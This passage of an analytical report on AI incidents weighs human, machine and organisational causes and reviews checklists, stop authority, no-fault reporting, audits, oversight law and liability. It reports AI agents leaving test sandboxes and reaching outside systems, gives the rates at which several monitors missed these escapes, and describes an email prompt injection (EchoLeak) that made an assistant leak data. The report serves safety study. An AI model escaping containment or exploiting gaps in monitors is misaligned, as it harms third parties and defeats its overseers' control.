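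The AIID's other main scheme for classifying causes omits human ones, so coders do not have to choose between people and machines. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes it as an analysis of a system's goals, its methods and the technical causes of its failure. A coder applying it to the Tempe crash could record the software's errors in classifying Herzberg but not the removal of the second operator.

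### The study of 214 workplace incidents

How common a cause appears can depend almost entirely on how it is defined. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) attributes 179 of 214 workplace incidents, or 83.6 per cent, to "misaligned AI". The paper uses that phrase for a system whose traits differed from those that workers wanted for the task, whereas in AI safety it usually refers to a system that pursues the wrong goals.

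The study started with 1,256 AIID incidents and used a language model to pick out those that happened at work and identify the tasks involved. In a survey, 202 workers chose the traits an AI should have for such tasks from 12 pairs of opposites, such as imaginative or practical. The study then used the language model to judge, from news reports of each incident, whether the AI had shown a trait the workers did not want and whether the incident would still have happened without it. One unwanted trait in one task was enough for the whole incident to count.

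The most common mismatch, in 58.8 per cent of the misaligned tasks, was a system that was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". Almost any malfunction fits that description, including a calculator giving wrong answers, so the figure does not measure deliberate conduct. A high percentage was also nearly certain, because workers want accurate tools and a tool's mistakes get into the news when they do damage.

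The definition of misalignment also obscures the part operators played. In the legal sector, 97 per cent of the incidents counted as misaligned, often because a tool had invented court cases. An invented case usually does harm only when a lawyer files it without checking, so most of these incidents would also count as automation bias. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues accept that other causes may have contributed and that their method cannot prove causation.

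The study also attributes about three-quarters of the misaligned tasks to developers. This claim is weaker still, because it rests on a survey of 197 developers rather than on the decisions of the people who built the systems. If the surveyed developers preferred a different trait from the workers, the study counts the mismatch as a possible design fault. This is reasonable evidence that developers and workers want different things, but poor evidence about who caused a particular incident.

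### One incident, three main causes

Meta's data exposure of March 2026, in which an employee acted on an agent's wrong answer, shows how far the choice of scheme matters. These are codings by hand, following each scheme's published definitions:

| Scheme | What the coder looks for | Main cause at Meta |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's critical reason | The last failure before the harm | The employee, who did not check the answer |
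| MIT's causal scheme | The entity that reports present as the main cause | The agent, which posted a wrong answer without approval |
| De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues | An unwanted trait without which the incident would not have happened | The tool's design, which was less precise than engineers want |

Each coding is defensible on the facts. If a database held 100 incidents like this one, one careful researcher could attribute them all to operators, another to machines and a third to design. The MIT coding could also change with the source, because a coder might blame the AI after reading a headline about a rogue agent, or the employee after reading the statement from Meta's spokesperson. None of the three codings points to the access control that let one employee expose the data, which is where an investigator of the organisation would begin.

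### Missing denominators

Even if every incident were coded correctly, the records would show only each cause's share of recorded incidents. Measuring how dangerous something is also requires knowing how many times it could have gone wrong. Suppose that operators supervise a million agent sessions and a lapse causes harm in 1 of every 10,000, while another 10,000 sessions run unsupervised and the agent causes harm by overreach in 1 of every 200. That produces 100 human failures and 50 machine failures. Human failures make up two-thirds of the incidents, yet an unsupervised session is 50 times as likely to end in harm as a supervised one. If the company then stopped supervising 100,000 of the million sessions and both failure rates stayed the same, it should expect 550 machine failures and 90 human ones.

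The right denominator for an incident rate is hard to choose. Anthropic found four serious incidents in about 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. AISI counted less serious events, but that cannot explain a ten-million-fold difference. Most of Anthropic's transcripts presumably gave the model no open route to a stranger's system and no reason to look for one, whereas AISI's agents had a hacking task and an internet connection. Of the incidents that Lemieux and Abouzeid studied, only AISI's had a published number of runs.

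### Who reports, and what they want to be true

Most recorded AI incidents are known because a journalist wrote about them or a company disclosed them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that people under-report harm so heavily that even a database that overcounts somewhat gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. That is probably right for totals, but the argument doesn't apply to the share of incidents attributed to each cause. The share attributed to machines will be too high if newspapers prefer stories about rogue machines, and the share attributed to people will be too low if companies quietly discipline careless staff.

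Evidence of what a model did is also more likely to be preserved than evidence of operator inattention or organisational failure. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of transcripts for misconduct by its models because software had recorded every action. No company has a comparable record of when its operators failed to look or when its managers dismissed a warning in a meeting. Successful supervision is recorded even less often, because there is usually no incident to report when an operator stops an agent in time. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues add that the AIID is biased towards newsworthy harm in the United States.

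Developers hold most of the evidence about their own systems and, as Ezell and colleagues note, have poor incentives to share it. Their interests can also bias their explanations in either direction. Amazon sells coding agents, so it had an interest in blaming a user, while a company that wants slower AI development, or wants its models to seem powerful, may gain from emphasising the AI's role. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI warned that its published cases do not reflect how often misalignment occurs. Explanations can also change after an incident has been recorded. An entry based on Anthropic's July account, for example, would now be out of date.

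### What investigators would need

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes the analysis of single incidents from the study of trends across many, and describes both as at an early stage for AI. A study of trends can't be more reliable than the single-incident analyses it summarises. Ezell and colleagues set out what those analyses would require for AI agents. They divide causes into system factors, such as training and standing instructions; contextual factors, such as the task, tools and available information; and cognitive errors, which are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act. They don't claim that agents think as people do.

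| Data | Examples | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, outside material, reasoning traces, actions and their times | What information reached the agent and what it did next |
| System documentation and access | Exact version, recent changes, training methods, a way to rerun the model | Whether design or training made the failure likely |
| Tool information | Permissions, errors, the state of each tool before and after | Whether the agent had too much access or a tool failed |

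Public incident databases contain almost none of the information needed to tell causes apart. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that researchers reported in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public record doesn't show whether the assistant mistook the instructions for its user's or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Only logs and reasoning traces could help show which happened, and companies often delete them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to keep nothing.

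Their list is almost entirely about the agent. It omits how many people were watching, what else they had to do, which alerts they received and who could stop the run. An investigator with every item on the list could reconstruct in detail what OpenAI's agents did and still not know why staff let the test continue on 27 June. The NTSB, by contrast, had records of both the people and the machine in the Tempe crash.

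A fair comparison of causes would need both sets of records, from an investigator who does not work for the developer, and a coding scheme that allows several causes for each incident. It would also need runs in which nothing went wrong. Serious incidents are too rare for a random sample to catch many, but medical researchers have a standard solution, the case-control study. Investigators would take every known incident and compare it with uneventful runs that had similar tasks and similar access. Suppose they found an unanswered alert in 60 per cent of the incidents and in 10 per cent of the uneventful runs. The odds of harm would then be 13.5 times as high after an unanswered alert:

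(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ÷ (0.1 ÷ 0.9) = 13.5

This method still can't rule out that something else, such as an overworked team, produced both the unanswered alerts and the harm. Experiments can do better, because researchers can change the model and the control separately. These invented results are for harmful actions in every 1,000 simulated runs:

| | Network closed | Network open by mistake |
|---|---|---|
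| Cautious model | 0 | 2 |
| Reckless model | 1 | 40 |

For a company with a reckless model and an open network, closing the network would prevent 39 of the 40 harmful actions, and replacing the model would prevent 38. The human lapse accounts for 97.5 per cent of the harm and the model's behaviour for 95 per cent. These shares add up to far more than 100 per cent because most of the harm requires both causes, and more data would not change that. When causes interact this strongly, it makes little sense to ask which causes more accidents, but a company can still estimate how much harm each repair would prevent and how much the repair would cost.

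## Which organisational and legal remedies have evidence behind them

People who blame organisations for AI accidents recommend independent safety staff and outside investigators, while those who blame the machine want stronger containment. Lawmakers have mainly required human oversight, incident reports and audits. Hardly anyone has measured how well these remedies work in AI companies, so the best evidence comes from aviation, medicine and other industries.

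### Checking a barrier before relying on it

Anthropic's models reached third parties' systems through a connection that two companies believed was closed. Someone could have discovered the mistake by trying the connection before the tests began. A US federal rule issued in 1989 requires a similar check when factory workers repair machines. They must cut the power, lock the switch and then verify that the machine has no power, usually by trying to start it. The last step protects a worker who has locked the wrong switch. However, a 2007 study by Bulzacchelli and colleagues did not detect an effect of the rule on deaths from machinery.

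Surgery offers clearer evidence that such checks can work, but also that they can stop working. Haynes and colleagues (2009) studied eight hospitals that introduced a checklist, which surgical teams went through aloud at three points in an operation. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients. When hospitals across Ontario adopted checklists, Urbach and colleagues (2014) found that deaths fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. The hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation. Some teams may have ticked the boxes without having the conversation, though Ontario's death rate was also lower to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

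Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, have the model itself look for a way out under close supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution. It also asks for a live monitor that ends the exercise if the model leaves its scope. An attempted escape is a better check than a signed form because it produces a result that someone else can inspect. A weak attempt can still miss flaws, and OpenAI had also tested its sandbox before its agents found the flaws in it.

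Rules for outside partners have a poor record when the customer does not inspect the work. In 1996 a maintenance contractor's mechanics signed for safety caps that they had not fitted to a set of oxygen generators. The generators started a fire in the hold of ValuJet Flight 592, and all 110 people aboard died. The NTSB blamed both the contractor and the airline, which had failed to oversee the contractor. Anthropic's partners have to commit to its practices, but a partner could make that commitment and not follow it. In July Anthropic promised more rigorous assurance work with its suppliers, which would catch such failures.

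### Authority to stop the work

OpenAI's staff saw agents crossing boundaries in late May and June, but the tests continued. One remedy is to name a person who can stop a run and specify when they must do so. Australian researchers tested a similar idea in a randomised trial of 23 hospitals, published in 2005. Twelve of the hospitals let staff call an emergency team whenever a patient met set warning criteria. Staff there called for emergency help 8.7 times per 1,000 admissions, against 3.1 in the other hospitals, but the trial found no clear reduction in cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care. Staff had called the team for only 30 per cent of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. Later studies have found more favourable results, although many only compared hospitals before and after the change.

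People who have the authority to raise an alarm may not use it. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, every worker was entitled to stop the job, but the crew explained away a failed pressure test and carried on until the well blew out. Anyone who stops work has to justify the immediate cost, and usually the work could have continued safely.

OpenAI has tried to change this default. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 19 July, responders began stopping runs about five and a half hours after the alert. Anyone with the logs can check whether responders met the deadline by comparing the time of each alert with the time of each pause.

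The rule will fail if staff routinely dismiss alerts as false, and something like this has happened at Anthropic. By spring 2026 the company was producing training exercises faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the exercises. Even then, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which left flawed exercises in training for longer. A company can detect this habit by having someone else recheck a sample of dismissed alerts.

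To protect people who raise the alarm, Barkett and colleagues recommend safety staff who report outside the chain of managers responsible for a release and who can halt the release even if those managers object. Managers would also have to answer safety objections in writing. Barkett and colleagues base these recommendations on the three disasters they studied, in which managers followed procedure when they overruled concerns raised through the proper channels. The paper doesn't compare companies with and without independent safety staff.

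Drug trials come closest to a working example of independent oversight. An independent committee sees the results before the drug company does and can recommend ending the trial. In December 2006 one such committee found more deaths among patients taking torcetrapib, a heart drug in which Pfizer had invested heavily, and Pfizer ended the trial at once. The committee could compare deaths in two groups of patients, an advantage that AI safety staff lack. Safety staff can also be independent mainly in name. NASA created a new safety office after losing Challenger, but the board that investigated the loss of Columbia found that safety staff still relied on funding from the programmes they oversaw.

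### Reports without blame

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided hitting the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but it had no established way to warn other airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976 to fill this gap. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names. Someone who reports an unintentional breach within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

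Protecting people from punishment seems to make them report more. After Denmark introduced this protection for air traffic controllers in 2001, their reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. That increase doesn't show whether crashes became less frequent. Aviation became much safer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from reports.

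Voluntary reporting misses most of the harm in hospitals. Classen and colleagues (2011) compared three ways of finding harm in the records of 795 patients. Of 393 harmful events, a structured review of the records found 354, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found four. Reports can also go unread if a system collects too many, and staff who never hear what happened to their reports have little reason to write another.

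AI companies can already search transcripts for what their agents did, as hospitals can search patient records, so they need reports mainly for what people noticed. A no-fault reporting system might have recorded that a team at OpenAI had noticed the message board in May, and passed this on to the people who rebuilt the package service in July. It would also help other companies by giving them accounts of near-misses, which the TWA crew never received. METR (2026), for example, voluntarily published two security incidents that it called near-misses, and described its response. In the first, attackers stole a key to public AI models. In the second, they probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR thinks neither incident exposed sensitive information.

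Anthropic described its July report as part of a "blameless postmortem culture". Avoiding blame is useful if it makes staff more candid, but a blameless report can still state who believed what. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with its partner without explaining what each side thought the other was doing. Another company would need that explanation to avoid the same mistake.

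### Who pays the investigator

The NTSB can require companies to hand over evidence, publishes its findings and does not depend on money from the companies it investigates. However, it cannot make them follow its recommendations. In 2017, after the fatal Autopilot crash near Williston, it recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit where their systems would work and monitor drivers better. The other five replied, but in February 2020 the board's chairman said that Tesla still had not. McGee's crash at Key Largo happened between the recommendation and his statement.

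No experiment has compared industries with and without an accident investigator like the NTSB, but there is good evidence on outside checks more generally. California's workplace safety regulator inspected some high-hazard companies at random, and Levine and colleagues (2012) found that injuries at those companies fell by 9.4 per cent compared with similar uninspected companies.

Who pays the auditor also matters. Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the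 factories polluted less. Because the experiment made these changes together, it does not show how much of the improvement came from payment alone.

Outside reviews of AI companies still depend on the companies' consent. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But they worked only from the company's own report, and readers cannot see any reviews that a company has vetoed. METR's later agreement to investigate Anthropic's test incidents is stronger because Anthropic is giving METR access to staff and to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents.

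OpenAI said in its first announcement about Hugging Face that its own Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review. It also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of what the models had done (OpenAI, 2026). Neither CrowdStrike nor the investigators from METR and Redwood Research had the NTSB's task of explaining the company's decisions.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

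The two companies published their main lists of reforms within a week of each other in August 2026. Both lists include finished work and plans, so the table separates finished work from plans, using the companies' own descriptions.

| | In place by the end of August | Under way or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A live monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test, ends the task and alerts a person; stronger isolation for high-risk internal hacking tests; practices for outside testers | Repairs to misconfigurations it found in its own tests; controls to stop staff accidentally running agents with weaker protection; stricter criteria for dismissing warnings |
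| OpenAI | Monitoring of reasoning in all training and tests where its more capable models use tools; automatic alerts to researchers and security staff; the 30-minute rule; more barriers between risky work and the internet | More isolated sandboxes; continuous testing of barriers; automatic shutdown in severe cases |

OpenAI also described clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve a restart, as part of a response plan it was still strengthening. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its main safety rules. Anthropic quickly put some of its promises into practice. In July it promised to expand its monitoring of tests, and a live monitor was running by the end of August.

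A large security effort can still miss the weak point. In April, before it knew of any incident, Anthropic began a company-wide security drive and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It later admitted that this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

Both companies tested whether their monitors would have caught the incidents. OpenAI's current system passed, although the company had improved it by studying the same events. Anthropic reported that its new live monitor reliably caught the behaviour. It also tried three older controls on its first three incidents:

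| Control | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking filters from its public products | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Automatic check from Claude Code | 66% of actions denied | 7% denied | 55% denied |
| Review of transcripts afterwards | About 1% of actions flagged | Caught, but only because the model had mentioned the harm | About 50% flagged |

The filters did best, but they would have stopped an ordinary hacking test as well. The instructions triggered them before the models had done anything, and Anthropic does not use them in such tests because they flag too much. The automatic check flagged too little with the research model, probably because it had instructions to allow hacking exercises and the attack looked like one. The new monitor was the only control that both allowed the test and caught every departure from it, but Anthropic built it after learning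 what to look for.

Catching past incidents is therefore a minimum standard, which even a monitor that stopped every run would meet. A better test would mix ordinary runs with new escape attempts staged by people who had not built the monitor, and would count both misses and false alarms.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed duties for human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

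Even then, the duties will not cover most of the cases that have prompted debate. The Act does not classify a coding agent as high-risk merely because it can delete a database, and it largely exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. Separate rules require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

American states have concentrated on incident reporting and audits. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, so it is too early to judge them. The Gujarat experiment suggests that who selects and pays the auditors will matter at least as much as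 how often audits take place.

A short reporting deadline achieves little if the definition of an incident is narrow. California's definition covers loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and some kinds of deception by a model, but not deception in a test designed to elicit it. Lemieux and Abouzeid think that nearly all of the incidents they studied in 2026 fall outside it, though they leave the question to lawyers. They also note that the law does not require developers to report how many runs went well, so regulators could count incidents but not calculate how often they occur.

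### Whether oversight rules can do harm

Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, argues that mandatory human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also found that because the policies assume people can do this, agencies can justify adopting faulty or controversial algorithms by saying that a person has the final say, and that person takes the blame if something goes wrong.

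The evidence on automation bias supports the first step. Article 14 is meant to keep overseers aware of their tendency to rely too much on a machine, but Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevent this over-reliance. The second step is harder to prove, because showing that a policy legitimised a bad system would require evidence that the agency would otherwise have rejected the system. Some agencies would have used the same system with no oversight.

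The best reply is that an organisation can measure oversight before relying on it. When Anthropic planted dangerous commands, testers refused only 13.6 per cent of them. That result supports Green's pessimism about unaided reviewers, but it also shows that a regulator does not have to take oversight on trust. An organisation that wanted to claim that its staff catch more than 90 per cent of planted errors would need to plant only 29 and see whether staff catch them all. If the true rate were 90 per cent, the chance of catching all 29 would be just under 5 per cent (0.9²⁹). To claim more than 99 per cent, it would need to plant 299 errors, and staff would have to catch every one.

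The two positions disagree less than they seem to, because Green also proposes that agencies show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. He adds that they should first justify using an algorithm at all, which no catch rate can do. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum catch rate. Under a lax reading, a provider could satisfy them with a stop button, a training course and a named person. An inspector can verify all three without learning whether anyone would press the button in time.

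### Who should pay for the harm

Unlike a mandate, liability leaves the choice of precaution to whoever would have to pay for the harm. Liability makes most sense when it falls on the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply.

| Party | What it can prevent | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Harm that is visible in time, with a working way to stop it | Workload, permissions, the model's habits |
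| Deploying organisation | Excessive permissions, missing backups, unanswered alerts | The model's training and hidden faults |
| Developer | Unsafe defaults, poor training, weak monitors, uncontained tests | How each customer sets up and supervises the product |

Suppose an unsafe default in a coding agent costs 1,000 companies an average of $10,000 each a year, and the developer could remove it for $1 million. Removing it would save $10 million a year, but no single company would gain enough to pay for it. If the developer has to cover the losses, it will remove the default. Now suppose each company could avoid the loss by changing a setting, at a cost of $500. That would cost $500,000 in total, so it would be cheaper to leave the losses with the companies, provided they know about the setting. These figures are invented, but they show why it isn't a good rule to make either the developer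 or the user bear the losses in every case.

The evidence that liability makes people more careful is mixed. Mello and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies of medical malpractice, most of which found no link between a greater risk of being sued and better care. The evidence from workplace accidents is more encouraging. Moore and Viscusi (1989) estimated that American workplace deaths would have been at least a fifth more common without the insurance for injured workers that employers must pay for. Larger employers pay higher premiums when they have more injuries, whereas a doctor's premium often depends little on the doctor's own record. Liability seems to work better when the party that pays can change working conditions and sees the cost of not changing them.

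This favours putting most liability on organisations, while keeping the operator responsible for conduct such as watching a phone during a test drive. Existing law allows this. The Benavides jury divided fault between driver and manufacturer, and since January 2026 California has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, cover software. Only individuals can claim under them, however, so a company whose servers were damaged by an AI agent would need another legal basis.

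The victim may also have been able to prevent the harm. Lemieux and Abouzeid quote Hugging Face's own analysis that its security system detected the attack but failed to "trigger the oncall team". They add that being able to stop an attack does not create a duty to stop it. If it did, a developer could pass the cost of damage by its escaped agents to any victim whose alarm system was imperfect.

Liability can also undermine no-fault reporting, since a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to write less down. Aviation separates the two reasonably well. ASRS protects people who report unintentional mistakes, but not those involved in crimes or accidents. Courts cannot use the NTSB's conclusions in a claim for damages, but injured people can still sue and have access to investigators' factual findings. AI companies could have a similar arrangement for near-misses, which would need an outside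 body to receive the reports and a law to protect the people who send them.
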